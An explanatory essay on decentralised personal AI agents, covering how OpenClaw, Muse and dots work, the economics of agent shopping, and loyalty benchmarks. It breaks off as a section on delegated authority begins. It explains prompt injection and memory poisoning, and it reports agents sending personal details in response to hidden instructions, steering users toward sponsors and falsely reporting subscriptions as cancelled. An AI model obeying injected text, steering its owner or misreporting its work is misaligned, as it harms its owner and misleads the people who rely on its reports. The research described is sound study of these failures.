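# Decentralised personal AI agents: the risks and benefits of software that remembers its users and acts for them

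## What a personal AI agent is and which parts can be decentralised

A personal AI agent is an AI system that keeps a lasting memory of one person and acts for that person across several services. A service is any website, bank, shop or app where the agent can do something. The person it acts for is its owner, who sets it up and can change or withdraw its permissions. Some owners run their agent on their own computer with open software, the best known being OpenClaw. Others use an agent that a company runs on its servers, such as Meta's Muse or OpenAI's dots. People tend to call the OpenClaw arrangement decentralised, but the word is imprecise because an agent has several parts, and an owner who controls one part may depend on a company for another.

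Personal agents grew out of chatbots and run on the same large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text in response to a prompt. A chatbot answers and then waits. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, attributes the difference to a loop in which the software around an agent calls the model repeatedly, so work can continue while the user is not looking. A loop alone does not make an agent personal. AutoGPT, which ran a model in an unattended loop in 2023, and OpenAI's Operator, which gave a model a web browser in January 2025, each took a task, worked on it and stopped. Liu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *nanoMuse*, which describes an open-source personal agent and the history of the field, observe that such systems act for a task and do not belong to a person.

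The missing piece was persistent memory, meaning stored notes that survive a session and that the software later reads back into the model. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the defining characteristic of a personal agent, whose behaviour depends on both the current instruction and files built up over earlier sessions. An owner who mentioned a nut allergy in March does not have to mention it again in June. Memory also gives an agent something to work on when it has no instructions. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that a dot without a task searches its owner's connected apps for ways to help, with read-only access during that time. One early tester's dot found that the tester had forgotten to bill a publication, drew up the invoice and held it for approval.

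Liu and colleagues also include accountability in their definition, so a personal agent must keep a log, a ledger and a list of its permissions that its owner can check afterwards. That describes well-made agents better than the whole class, since a program can hold someone's memory and passwords and still keep poor records. The word "agent" also doesn't imply much independence. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in early 2026 and placed them at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out a well-defined sub-task, such as sending an email. An agent at level 3 can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control back to a person, which the agents in the study could not do reliably.

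An agent can also serve one person while someone else controls it. A user agent is controlled by the person it serves. A platform agent, like a shop's sales assistant, is controlled by a company with its own interests in the outcome. An OpenClaw agent on its owner's laptop is close to a pure user agent. Muse and dots are mixed cases, since the owner grants and withdraws permissions and the company controls most of the rest.

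### From OpenClaw to the company agents

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. Nous Research had released a similar open-source program, Hermes Agent, that July. Steinberger's project was later called CLAWDIS and then Clawdbot. It became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after trademark complaints from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenClaw three days later. Interest in it rose sharply in the same weeks, as did the popularity of Moltbook, a social network for agents. On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was moving to OpenAI and that he planned a non-profit OpenClaw Foundation to look after the project. In March the Chinese government restricted the software in state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, while several Chinese local governments announced measures to build an industry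 around it. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026 with faster installation, a redesigned interface and sessions that several people can share. Its sandbox, an isolated space for running untrusted code, is still off by default.

Several large companies released personal agents in August and September 2026. Elon Musk's X launched Grok Bot in beta in August, according to Grantham-Philips. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent for billions of people, free for most purposes and usable without technical experience. A new company called Today released an agent of the same name on 15 September, Manus released Cue on 28 September, and OpenAI launched dots a day later for ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium subscribers. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and made it available in the European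 Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, according to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Liu and colleagues find that the agents from Meta, Today, Manus and OpenAI share one architecture: a computer for each person or agent in the vendor's cloud, light apps on the person's devices, and a model that the vendor trains.

It is much less clear how many people use such agents day to day than how many could. OpenClaw's page on GitHub, where developers share code, had 247,000 stars by 2 March 2026, but a star is a bookmark and doesn't show that anyone is running the agent. Shapira and colleagues report that Moltbook had 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, but one person can register any number. In September, Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) still described agents like OpenClaw as popular among developers but not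 widely adopted. By mid-October, Grantham-Philips reported a steep rise in downloads of the Muse app but gave no number. The December expansion of dots is the year's largest step in access for paying ChatGPT users, but it is not yet evidence of use.

### One turn of the cycle

A harness is the software around a language model that gives it memory, tools, a schedule and message channels. OpenClaw is a harness with no model of its own, so the owner connects one. The owner can use a model over the internet from a model provider, the organisation that supplies the language model an agent runs on, or use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's servers. Shapira and colleagues describe in some detail how the early 2026 version of OpenClaw works.

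The agent works in turns. A turn begins when a message arrives through a channel such as Telegram or Discord, or when a timer goes off. The harness then puts together the model's input text, which always includes plain-text files with the agent's persona, operating instructions, conventions for using tools and a profile of the owner. These files, which have names such as SOUL.md and USER.md, are filled in through a dialogue on first launch.

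The model reads the files together with the new message and returns text. The text may answer the owner, and it may also name a tool and the details needed to run it, such as which page to open or what message to send to which address. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model returns a reply that contains no tool request.

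OpenClaw stores its memory in one file of selected long-term notes and a separate log for each day, to which the agent only adds. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a conversation grows too long, the harness compresses it, but first prompts the agent to save anything important. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions, so a remark in one chat can change how it behaves days later, even if nobody changes the code.

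Long-term notes soon outgrow the context, and the agent needs a way to find the right ones. Zhang and colleagues set out the usual method. An embedding model turns each stored note into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. It does the same with the new request. The software then scores every note *m* against the request *q* by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

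S(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

A score near 1 means that the vectors point in almost the same direction. The software copies the *k* highest-scoring notes in front of the request, and the model answers using both. The score measures only similarity of subject, not whether a note is appropriate to use, so a note on the owner's medical condition can score highly against a work email that uses similar words.

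The model receives the owner's instructions, old notes, web pages and emails from strangers as text in the same context. Prompt injection exploits this with text in a message or web page that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or hostile content into the agent's persistent memory, where it affects later actions.

Timers let the agent act without waiting for a message. By default, OpenClaw starts a background check, which it calls a heartbeat, every 30 minutes. The harness opens a turn by instructing the model to go through a checklist file and raise anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the model returns a set phrase, which the harness discards, and the owner sees nothing. Every turn includes the profile and instruction files, so an owner who uses a hosted model sends them to the provider 48 times a day without typing anything.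 Scheduled jobs, or cron jobs, run at particular times instead, such as a briefing at seven each morning or a calendar check in 20 minutes. They can run in a session separate from the main conversation and deliver the result to a particular channel.

The agents of early 2026 fell well short of always-on service. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and a person had to restart a job or tell the agent to check its email. An upgrade on 10 February fixed some of these problems. Afterwards, the agents still did not use the timers to advance a long project unless their operators explained exactly how, and they kept asking for instructions. Version 2.0 of the software is more than six months newer, so these findings are more useful for understanding how the parts fit together than for judging what an agent can do now.

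Skills and access tokens also determine how far an agent can reach. A skill is an add-on of instructions or code, often written by a third party, that teaches an agent a task. In OpenClaw, a skill is a folder containing an instruction file, and skills in the agent's own workspace take precedence over those that came with the software. An access token is a string that a service issues to a program in place of a password, usually for a limited purpose, and that the owner can cancel later. Shapira and colleagues give the example of read-only access to a Google Calendar. Such limits offer little protection if the agent runs on its owner's personal computer, where an OpenClaw agent can by default reach all local files, credentials and services. The researchers avoided this by giving each agent a virtual machine (a software-defined computer on a rented server) and connecting only what they chose.

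### A dinner, step by step

Meta advertises Muse with the example of a dinner party, where the agent suggests a menu and recalls the guests' dietary restrictions. The same example shows how the cycle works when several people have agents. Suppose Ana runs OpenClaw at home with a hosted model. She messages her agent on Telegram to say that Ben, Chloe and Dev are coming to dinner on Saturday, and asks it to find out about their allergies and plan a menu. Ben also runs OpenClaw, Chloe uses Muse, and Dev has no agent.

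Ana's message starts a turn. The harness loads her files and passes them to the model with the message. The model returns a request to search memory for the three names, and the harness finds an old note that Dev avoids shellfish. On the next pass, the model drafts three emails, and the harness uses the access token for Ana's mailbox to send them. The agent records in the day's log that three replies are outstanding, adds the inbox to its checklist, and tells Ana that it has sent the questions. The turn then ends, and nothing runs until the next trigger.

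The email to Ben arrives at an address his agent manages and starts a turn with Ben's profile, which mentions peanuts, in the context. Whether the agent replies without asking Ben depends on how he has set it up. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, agents answered routine emails on their own and referred odd or suspicious ones to their owners. A question about dinner looks routine, so Ben's agent answers within a minute or so, and Ben may never see the exchange. Chloe's Muse also drafts a reply, but Meta has designed it to check with the person before sending an email, so the draft waits for Chloe's approval. Dev reads the email in the evening and writes back himself.

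Half an hour after the first turn, a heartbeat on Ana's machine opens the inbox, finds the message about peanuts and adds it to the log. Later heartbeats find nothing new, so the agent doesn't message Ana. By the next morning all three have answered. The agent proposes a menu, schedules a shopping reminder for Saturday at ten, and writes Ben's allergy into the long-term notes, where a search may find it a year later.

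Ben's allergy was first recorded in a file on his own computer. That information passed through his model provider, the email companies and Ana's model provider before it reached Ana's disk, even though most people would call both of their agents decentralised.

### Five layers

An agent has five layers: the model, the machine, the memory, the credentials and identity, and the skills and channels. Each layer can be held by one central company or by many separate holders. Each is also an intervention point, where someone can pause, correct, limit or end what the agent does.

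**Model.** OpenClaw works with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek and others, and the owner can switch between them. The nanoMuse agent of Liu and colleagues lists eighteen providers and can also use a model server on the owner's machine. Muse comes with Meta's Muse Spark, and dots launched on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An open-weight model decentralises this layer only if the owner runs it. Someone who uses DeepSeek through a company's servers is still using a hosted model, and its only advantage over other hosted models is that the same weights are available elsewhere.

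**Machine.** OpenClaw runs on a computer or server of the owner's choosing, Muse on a virtual machine per person in Meta's cloud, and a dot on a cloud computer that OpenAI supplies. Even open software may run on somebody else's machines, as the agents in the trial by Shapira and colleagues did at Fly.io, a hosting company. Liu and colleagues point out that a cloud computer can reach only services with a web page or a programming interface, and that many everyday apps, including banking and government services, have neither. Their own agent can operate an Android phone's screen directly, but keeping everything on one device weakens separation. Meta keeps the real credentials on a host outside the agent's reach, whereas on a single device the agent runs alongside the program that checks it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that whoever compromises the device has also compromised the agent.

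**Memory.** The agents' memory designs differ less than their business models. Liu and colleagues read a copy of Muse's production instructions, whose origin they could not verify. It describes a memory file, a file on who the agent is and a file on who the owner is, with the same names that OpenClaw uses. Muse adds a map of the people and groups in the owner's life, with one file for each. The owner can open and edit the memory files, and can tell Muse to forget particular things. Owners have less control over a dot's memory. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) quotes OpenAI's help pages as saying that users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". A dot and ChatGPT share memories, and switching off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but does not delete what the dot already has.

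Storing an agent's files at home does not guarantee that their contents stay there. According to nanoMuse's documentation, if the owner uses their own provider key and a single device, nothing leaves the device except the model calls. But those calls include the owner's profile and any notes the search has found. Memory can also be stored in a company's data centre and remain under the owner's control. In September Meta announced a version of Muse, due later in 2026, that would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key only the owner holds, so that Meta could not read it.

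**Credentials and identity.** OpenClaw keeps passwords and keys on the machine it runs on, and version 2.0 does not encrypt the ones in its store. According to Liu and colleagues, Muse holds a substitute token, which the system replaces with the real credential at the edge of the network after Sentinel gives permission. Sentinel is a separate program that must approve everything Muse sends to the internet. Since 2 December, dots have been able to sign in to websites with saved logins after the owner approves. Xcelcor reports that a login from the password manager 1Password never reaches the model, and that the dot stays signed in until the session expires. The password therefore stays in the owner's password manager, but a browser on OpenAI's computers holds the live session.

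An agent's identity is separate from its passwords. An agent may act under its owner's name, from the owner's accounts, or have a name of its own. Manus Cue gives each agent an email address, a phone number and a wallet. Riley describes specialist agents from OpenAI that an employer equips with their own identity and credentials for a single job. In either case, the service that issued the account can close it.

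**Skills and channels.** An OpenClaw owner can choose skills written by many different people, and a messaging company such as Telegram or Discord carries the messages. Muse users write in Meta's own app or in WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, and Meta decides which skills and connections are allowed. In October Meta published an open kit for building gadgets that pair with Muse, though each gadget needs a token from the company. Dots reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins, and people talk to them in ChatGPT, Slack or Teams.

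The most decentralised arrangement is the self-sovereign agent. Its makers set it up so that no single person or company holds its keys or can change it, whereas in every other arrangement an owner or a company has that control. They can split the key to the agent's accounts among several holders, so that a certain number of them must act together, or they can lock the key inside the running program. The agent still needs a model that somebody trained and computers that somebody owns.

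| Agent | Model | Machine | Memory | Credentials and identity | Skills and channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with a hosted model | Model provider | Owner, or a host the owner chooses | Owner holds the files; the provider receives what each turn loads | Owner; services issue the accounts | Owner chooses; third parties write skills, messaging companies carry messages |
| OpenClaw with a local open-weight model | Owner runs a copy; the maker trained it | Owner | Owner | Owner; services issue the accounts | Owner chooses; third parties write skills, messaging companies carry messages |
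| Meta's Muse | Meta | Meta, one virtual machine per person | Meta stores it; owner can read and edit files | Meta stores them; owner grants and withdraws access | Mostly Meta, including WhatsApp |
| OpenAI's dots | OpenAI | OpenAI, one cloud computer per dot | OpenAI; owner cannot view or delete single memories | Owner's password manager holds saved logins; OpenAI holds the signed-in session | OpenAI's plugins; ChatGPT, Slack and Teams |
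| Self-sovereign agent | A provider, or the maker of an open-weight model | Whoever rents or lends it computers | No single holder, if the design succeeds | No single holder | Depends on which services and channels accept it |

An owner who runs an open-weight model locally controls the most of their agent, but also does the work of a small IT department. This owner still relies on a model that someone else trained, skills that strangers wrote, and accounts that services can revoke.

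### Many owners, few models

The model is the least decentralised part of a personal agent. The six agents that Shapira and colleagues tested each had their own machine, memory and accounts, but four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Similarly, a million people could each run OpenClaw at home with their own profile and still send every turn to a handful of providers. Shapira and colleagues divide the influences on an agent's behaviour between the owner, who contributes instruction files, permissions and settings, and the provider, which contributes the model's training and built-in limits, shared by all its customers.

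Agents that share a model can fail together. Suppose that each agent harmfully misreads one web page in a hundred, and that a million agents read the same page. If they fail independently, about 10,000 will misread it, with a standard deviation of about 100. If they all run on one model with the same fault, and the page alone determines whether the fault appears, then 99 pages in a hundred cause no failures and the remaining page causes a million. The average is 10,000 per page in both cases, so an owner who looks only at their own agent cannot tell them apart. Real agents fall somewhere in between, since their memories and instructions differ and a model's output varies from one run to the next. But the more owners share a model, the closer the result is to the second case.

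Sharing also speeds up repair. Liu and colleagues report, based on Muse's instructions, that Meta replaces each person's virtual machine about once an hour and keeps the stored files. A correction to the software can therefore reach every owner the same day, but so can a new mistake. Owners of OpenClaw choose when to upgrade the harness, but those with a hosted model receive the provider's changes to the model even if they upgrade nothing. A provider cannot change an owner's local copy of an open-weight model, so a fault in the weights stays with everyone who downloaded them until they each install another model.

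## The case for agents that answer to their users

Owners who control more of their agent also take on more work, and the main argument that the work is worth it comes from economics. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, describe what agents could save the people who use them. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that companies will turn agents to their own ends unless people control them. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

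1. Searching, comparing, haggling and filling in forms cost people time and money.
2. Agents cut those costs.
3. An agent that belongs to a platform has a conflict of interest.
4. So people gain most from agents that they control.

The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, which is that an agent under its owner's control is capable and stays loyal under pressure.

### The price of a quote

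Transaction costs are what people spend on using a market, apart from the price of the thing they buy. Shahidi and colleagues include the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Many consumers skip this work and end up with worse deals, such as a phone contract that doesn't suit how they use their phone. An agent can do much of the work for the price of the computing, and it can negotiate over a long period. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027.

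The economist George Stigler published the classic model of price search in 1961. A buyer decides how many quotes to get, pays a cost for each, and takes the lowest. Suppose that repair firms quote between $80 and $120 for the same job, with every price in that range equally likely. On average, *n* quotes divide the $40 range into *n* + 1 equal gaps, and the lowest quote lies one gap above $80:

expected lowest price = 80 + 40/(n + 1)

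The *n*th quote therefore lowers the expected price by 40/(n(n + 1)), and a buyer should keep getting quotes while that amount exceeds the cost of a quote. If each phone call takes up $3 of the buyer's time, the buyer should stop after the third quote, which saves $3.33, because the fourth would save only $2. If an agent can get a quote for $0.05, the buyer should stop after the 27th.

| Quotes | Expected lowest price | Price plus search at $3 a quote | Price plus search at $0.05 a quote |
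|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.00 | $103.00 | $100.05 |
| 2 | $93.33 | $99.33 | $93.43 |
| 3 | $90.00 | **$99.00** | $90.15 |
| 4 | $88.00 | $100.00 | $88.20 |
| 10 | $83.64 | $113.64 | $84.14 |
| 27 | $81.43 | $162.43 | **$82.78** |
| 50 | $80.78 | $230.78 | $83.28 |

The agent saves its owner $16.22, of which $8.57 comes from a better price and $7.65 from lower search costs. Nearly half the benefit would therefore remain even if the agent found no better deal than its owner would have.

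There is also some evidence from real shoppers. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) cites a randomised field trial in which a tool that showed the full price, including fees, removed most of the overcharge its users would otherwise have paid. But the repair job is an easy case, because the buyer cares only about price. Shahidi and colleagues contrast someone selling a house, who mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, with someone buying one, who may care about schools, noise, light and many other things. An agent has more chances to make a mistake when its user has more preferences to explain.

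### When every buyer has an agent

The calculation assumes that sellers' prices stay the same. A firm that quotes $100 wins a buyer who gets three quotes one time in four, because both rivals must quote more, but it wins a buyer who gets 27 quotes only about once in 67 million. If every buyer has an agent, the firm must cut its price, make its offer harder to compare, or close. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) therefore expect easier search to intensify competition, which would also help buyers who have no agent.

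Shahidi and colleagues are less sure, partly because economists once made the same prediction about the internet. But price differences persisted online, and sellers found ways to obscure their prices. Where products differ, easier search can raise prices, because buyers who find exactly what they like are less willing to switch.

Quotes also cost sellers money. If each one takes $1 of staff time, a buyer who asks for 27 instead of three costs sellers an extra $24 in total, which is more than the $16.22 the buyer saved. Employers already face a similar problem with job applications written with AI's help. Sellers can respond by charging for access. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, has introduced a feature that lets sites charge automated visitors. If such charges raised the buyer's cost per quote to $0.50, the best number of quotes in the example would fall from 27 to eight.

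Huang and Xiao simulated what happens to the savings when sellers adapt. Language models played six car rental firms and 200 renters, half of whom received an assistant. The firms offered a daily rate of about $70, below their cost of $80, and made up the difference with two charges. The first was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which only the renter could avoid, by driving to a pump. The second was a pre-selected add-on of up to $12, which an assistant could cancel online.

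Assistants cut their users' spending by $13.70 per day of renting when the rental firms could not change their terms. When the firms could, they raised the daily rate by $4.40 and lowered their fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. About $5.00 of this came from lower bills. The other $3.70 came from helping users rent cars they would otherwise have missed, since about one in seven unassisted renters failed to secure a car and had to take taxis. The firms had little effect on that part of the saving.

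Standard theory predicts that people without an assistant pay for other people's savings. The fees subsidise the daily rate, so if half the customers stop paying a fee that brings in $10, the rate must rise by $5 for everyone. In the simulation, people without assistants paid only $0.40 a day more, with a 95% interval from $0.60 less to $1.30 more. The firms had largely given up the fees, which helped everyone. Real markets may differ, because the simulated renters opened the fine print on 82.5% of days, while in field tracking only 0.1% to 1% of shoppers opened a licence agreement.

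Sellers can also obstruct agents. Assistants with permission to cancel the add-on normally did so in time on 97% of rentals, but on only 13% when the firm required a phone call. Even when agents choose better, buyers may not be better off. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) simulated a market with two sellers, in which agents with a calculator picked the best offer 84% of the time, against 69% for agents that saw a verified total price. Yet buyers did better with verified totals once sellers had adjusted, at least in the outcome worst for consumers. That advantage is uncertain, since the estimates ranged from a loss to a gain when the scenarios varied.

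A user agent that hides its searches protects its owner, but later shoppers may learn less as a result. Shoppers learn from what earlier shoppers tried and rejected, and *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) models how this learning depends on what a platform observes and shares.

### A company's agent and its conflict of interest

A platform acts as an intermediary between buyers and sellers and takes a cut, unlike a lawyer, who represents one client. Kapoor and colleagues expect a platform's agent to be the same kind of intermediary, but with far more detailed information about its user. It could favour the company's own products or those of advertisers, and a user who no longer looks at the alternatives would be less likely to notice. They predicted in 2025 that established platforms and their challengers would produce the first successful agents, and the releases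 from Meta and OpenAI in September 2026 fit that prediction.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which carry one person's instructions from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A bowling-shoe agent is easy to start using and may perform better on its platform because it has access to the platform's data, but it may also ignore better offers elsewhere. A bring-your-own agent can compare sites, but a site can slow it down or shut it out. Amazon has sued Perplexity over a shopping agent, and some banks block agents.

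Hosting an agent does not by itself create a conflict of interest. A company funded by subscriptions has less reason to steer its users than one that sells advertising. As Liu and colleagues put it, "whoever pays decides". The copy of Muse's instructions they read directs the agent to work for one person only, not for Meta or anyone else. But Meta, unlike its users, can change those instructions.

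An assistant can steer its user in ways that are hard to spot. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines an assistant that favours a sponsor only through its choice of questions. Suppose a sponsored laptop has an excellent battery and a poor keyboard. The assistant asks how much battery life matters, never mentions typing, and passes the user's truthful answers to a recommender that has no information about the sponsorship. The recommender can pick the wrong laptop even if it uses those answers correctly.

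Cruder bias is easier to remove. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user instruction of about thirty tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, eliminated the preference for sponsored products in all twelve models it covers. According to the paper, user-side remedies do not apply to harmful sponsored products. The instruction also helps only users who know to give it. Both studies show that agents can steer users in test conditions, but neither measures how often commercial agents do so.

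### Testing whether agents stay loyal

*SovereignPA-Bench*, by Liu (2026), who is not a nanoMuse author, tests agents that work for a user on websites whose operators have other interests. It has 192 booking situations, such as reserving a flight or renting a flat. Each comes in a plain version and nine variants that each change one thing, such as adding a sponsored listing, a countdown or a form requesting too much information. To succeed, an agent must place the right order, share only what the service needs, ask for consent where the user requires it, stay within its spending authority and report truthfully. The benchmark counts unnecessary questions separately, since an agent could otherwise succeed by asking about everything.

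Across 17 open-weight models, success rates ranged from 2% to 82%. The tasks were feasible, since a simple rule-based program scored 100% without asking any unnecessary questions. More successful models also tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions (rank correlation −0.67), partly because the weakest models repeated themselves.

Requests for data caused the most harm. Adding two unneeded fields marked "recommended" to a form raised the share of runs in which the agent sent an unneeded detail from 2.4% to 58%. When reviews contained hidden instructions requesting a personal detail, the agent sent it to the provider in 41% of attempts, compared with 0.7% without them. Sponsored labels raised purchases of the promoted option only from 11% to 12%, but the user had told the agent to choose the cheapest suitable option, and every price was visible.

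The benchmark also includes 288 subscription cancellations. When the user had ruled out special offers in advance, no agent accepted one or agreed to a pause. Without that instruction, agents did so in 168 of 1,343 obstructed attempts, nearly all of them by three models. In 184 of the 440 obstructed attempts that failed, the agent told the user that the subscription was cancelled. A checklist in the prompt raised booking success by at most nine percentage points, and a filter that hid promotions and optional fields raised it by about five.

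Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, looked at dealings with another party instead. Their benchmark contains 10,298 examples in six domains, including bargaining and financial advice. Half of the problem is keeping secrets. A second language model reads only the conversation and tries to work out the user's private facts, and the leakage score is

L = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

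where *w* is the seriousness of each fact, from 1 to 3, and *s* is how much of it the opponent recovers, from 0 to 1. Take a tenant whose agent should protect a maximum rent (weight 3), a moving date (2) and a liking for quiet streets (1). If the landlord's side learns the whole of the first, a third of the second and none of the third, leakage is (3 + 0.66)/6, or 61%. The other half of the problem is resisting manipulation, which the benchmark measures by whether the agent still makes the decision that the genuine evidence supports.

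Huang and colleagues then trained three small open-weight models by rewarding replies that advanced the task and gave little away.

| Model | Leakage | Leakage after training | Correct decisions | Correct decisions after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | – | 87.9% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | – | 84.1% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.6% | 71.3% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.6% | 80.5% |
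| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 53.7% | 65.7% |

The trained Llama model leaked half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 but was much easier to mislead, which could be a problem for owners who run small models at home. Most of the improvement in secrecy carried over to an opponent not used in training, and false or misleading statements stayed at or below 3.1% of replies. Training in mathematics brought no comparable gain, so loyalty seems to need its own training.

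These results support the idea that owners can have loyal agents, but they also suggest that control alone is not enough. Every agent in SovereignPA-Bench worked only for the user, yet most failed more often than they succeeded. Neither benchmark compares a user agent with a platform agent on the same task, which is the most important comparison for this argument.

### Disabled people and carers

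People who find searching hardest have the most to gain from an agent. If pain, fatigue or an inaccessible website raises the cost of a quote in the repair example to $10, a second quote would save only $6.67, so the buyer stops at one and spends $110 in all. An agent that brings the total down to $82.78 saves this buyer $27.22, compared with $16.22 for the buyer whose quotes cost $3.

Interruptions also cost such a buyer more. In SovereignPA-Bench, the rule-based program that checked with the user before every step asked 2.12 unnecessary questions per task. At $10 each, those would take $21.20 off the saving.

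*AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from the US think tank New America, describes an agent that renews a driving licence and applies for a disability parking permit at the same time. The same agent might submit an outdated medical record, and its owner could lose a benefit without explanation. The brief recommends alternative input methods, support for several languages and a way to contest consequential decisions. Its examples are hypothetical, and only trials with disabled people could show how large the gains are.

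Agents could save carers hours of work on forms and appointments. But when a daughter sets up an agent for her father, she may control its permissions while it acts on his accounts. If they want different things, the principle that an agent should answer to its user does not settle whose wishes it should follow.

### Taking the memory elsewhere

The longer an agent works for someone, the harder it is to replace. New America describes a "context flywheel", in which an agent that knows more about its owner serves them better and so learns more. Suppose teaching a new agent would take ten hours, which the owner values at $20 each. If the current agent's steering costs the owner $15 a month, they would need more than thirteen months after switching to recover the $200 worth of time. Portable memory would shorten that wait and give the agent's provider a reason not to steer its users.

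AI companies have begun to help people switch from rival assistants. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) announced tools for importing memories and chat history from other AI apps into Gemini, starting in the Arab world in March. *Claude Adds Ability to Import Memory From Other AI Providers*, from Engineer's Codex, describes a similar feature in Claude that takes less than a minute to use. The user pastes a prepared prompt into the old assistant and copies its answer into Claude's settings.

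That route transfers a summary written by the old company's model, whereas an OpenClaw owner can copy the actual memory files. Liu and colleagues want each line of memory to include its date, the model that wrote it and how certain that model was, so that a new model can distinguish what the owner said from what an older model guessed. New America warns that companies can restrict access to their services and give their own agents better connections, so an agent may be able to do less after a move even if its memory is intact.

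### Stronger and weaker agents

Users also have to notice that an agent is serving them poorly before they can decide to leave it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and gave instructions in a short interview. The agents then negotiated without further human involvement. In the version whose deals were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

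Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each roughly an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one version, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect.

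The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, while people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums, and Anthropic sells both models, but random assignment makes the price difference hard to dismiss.

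A serious objection to relying on user agents is that people who can pay for a stronger model may take money from those who cannot. Supporters can reply that bargaining is already unequal. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent could give someone who buys a house once a decade some of a professional's experience. They also expect the benefit of extra computing power to level off. Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to computing power and capable open models, and suggest that owners could tell their agents to deal only with agents of similar ability.

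None of these replies removes the problem for people who choose a small local model to keep control. Avoiding a company's steering may save them less than they lose to a better negotiator.

### Self-hosting and legal duties

People have been able to run their own email, calendars and photo storage for about twenty years, but few have. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attempts to decentralise digital services often failed. They think agents have better prospects because an agent can be useful to one person before anyone else uses one. A new social network is useless without other members, but an agent can collect messages from the networks its owner already uses. Agents may also take over some of the technical work that put people off running their own services.

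Many people are still unlikely to choose a self-hosted agent on principle when Muse is free for most purposes and takes no technical skill. A self-hosted agent has to offer benefits they would notice, such as one memory that works with several companies' models, or changes that a vendor would not make. Not everyone needs to host their own agent, either. Kapoor and colleagues expect small companies to build user agents on open models, though they concede that those companies would face the same temptations as the platforms. Some supporters also value dispersed control as a safeguard against concentrated power.

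The law could instead require a company's agent to be loyal. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, must put a client's interests first. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies this duty to AI developers and treats a conflict of interest as a breach even if no harm follows. On this view, correcting an agent's behaviour is not enough while its developer still profits from keeping users engaged and controls the features that affect them. The paper proposes independent review of training and testing, and developers would have to give written reasons whenever they put engagement ahead of users' interests.

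Such a duty could protect people who would never run a server, including from steering they wouldn't notice. But it would be difficult to enforce. An assistant that asks only about battery life leaves a record of reasonable questions and truthful answers, so a reviewer would have to compare the questions it asked with the ones it could have asked.

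## What the user has authorised the agent to do

An agent that works only for its owner can still do things the owner never agreed to. Delegated authority is the power to act for another person within limits that person sets, as when someone asks a neighbour to collect and sign for a parcel. Neighbours leave most of these limits unspoken, but an agent's owner has to put them into instructions and settings. This can create differences between four things that people seldom need to tell apart: what the owner said, what the owner meant, what the permissions allow, and what others may reasonably assume the agent can do.

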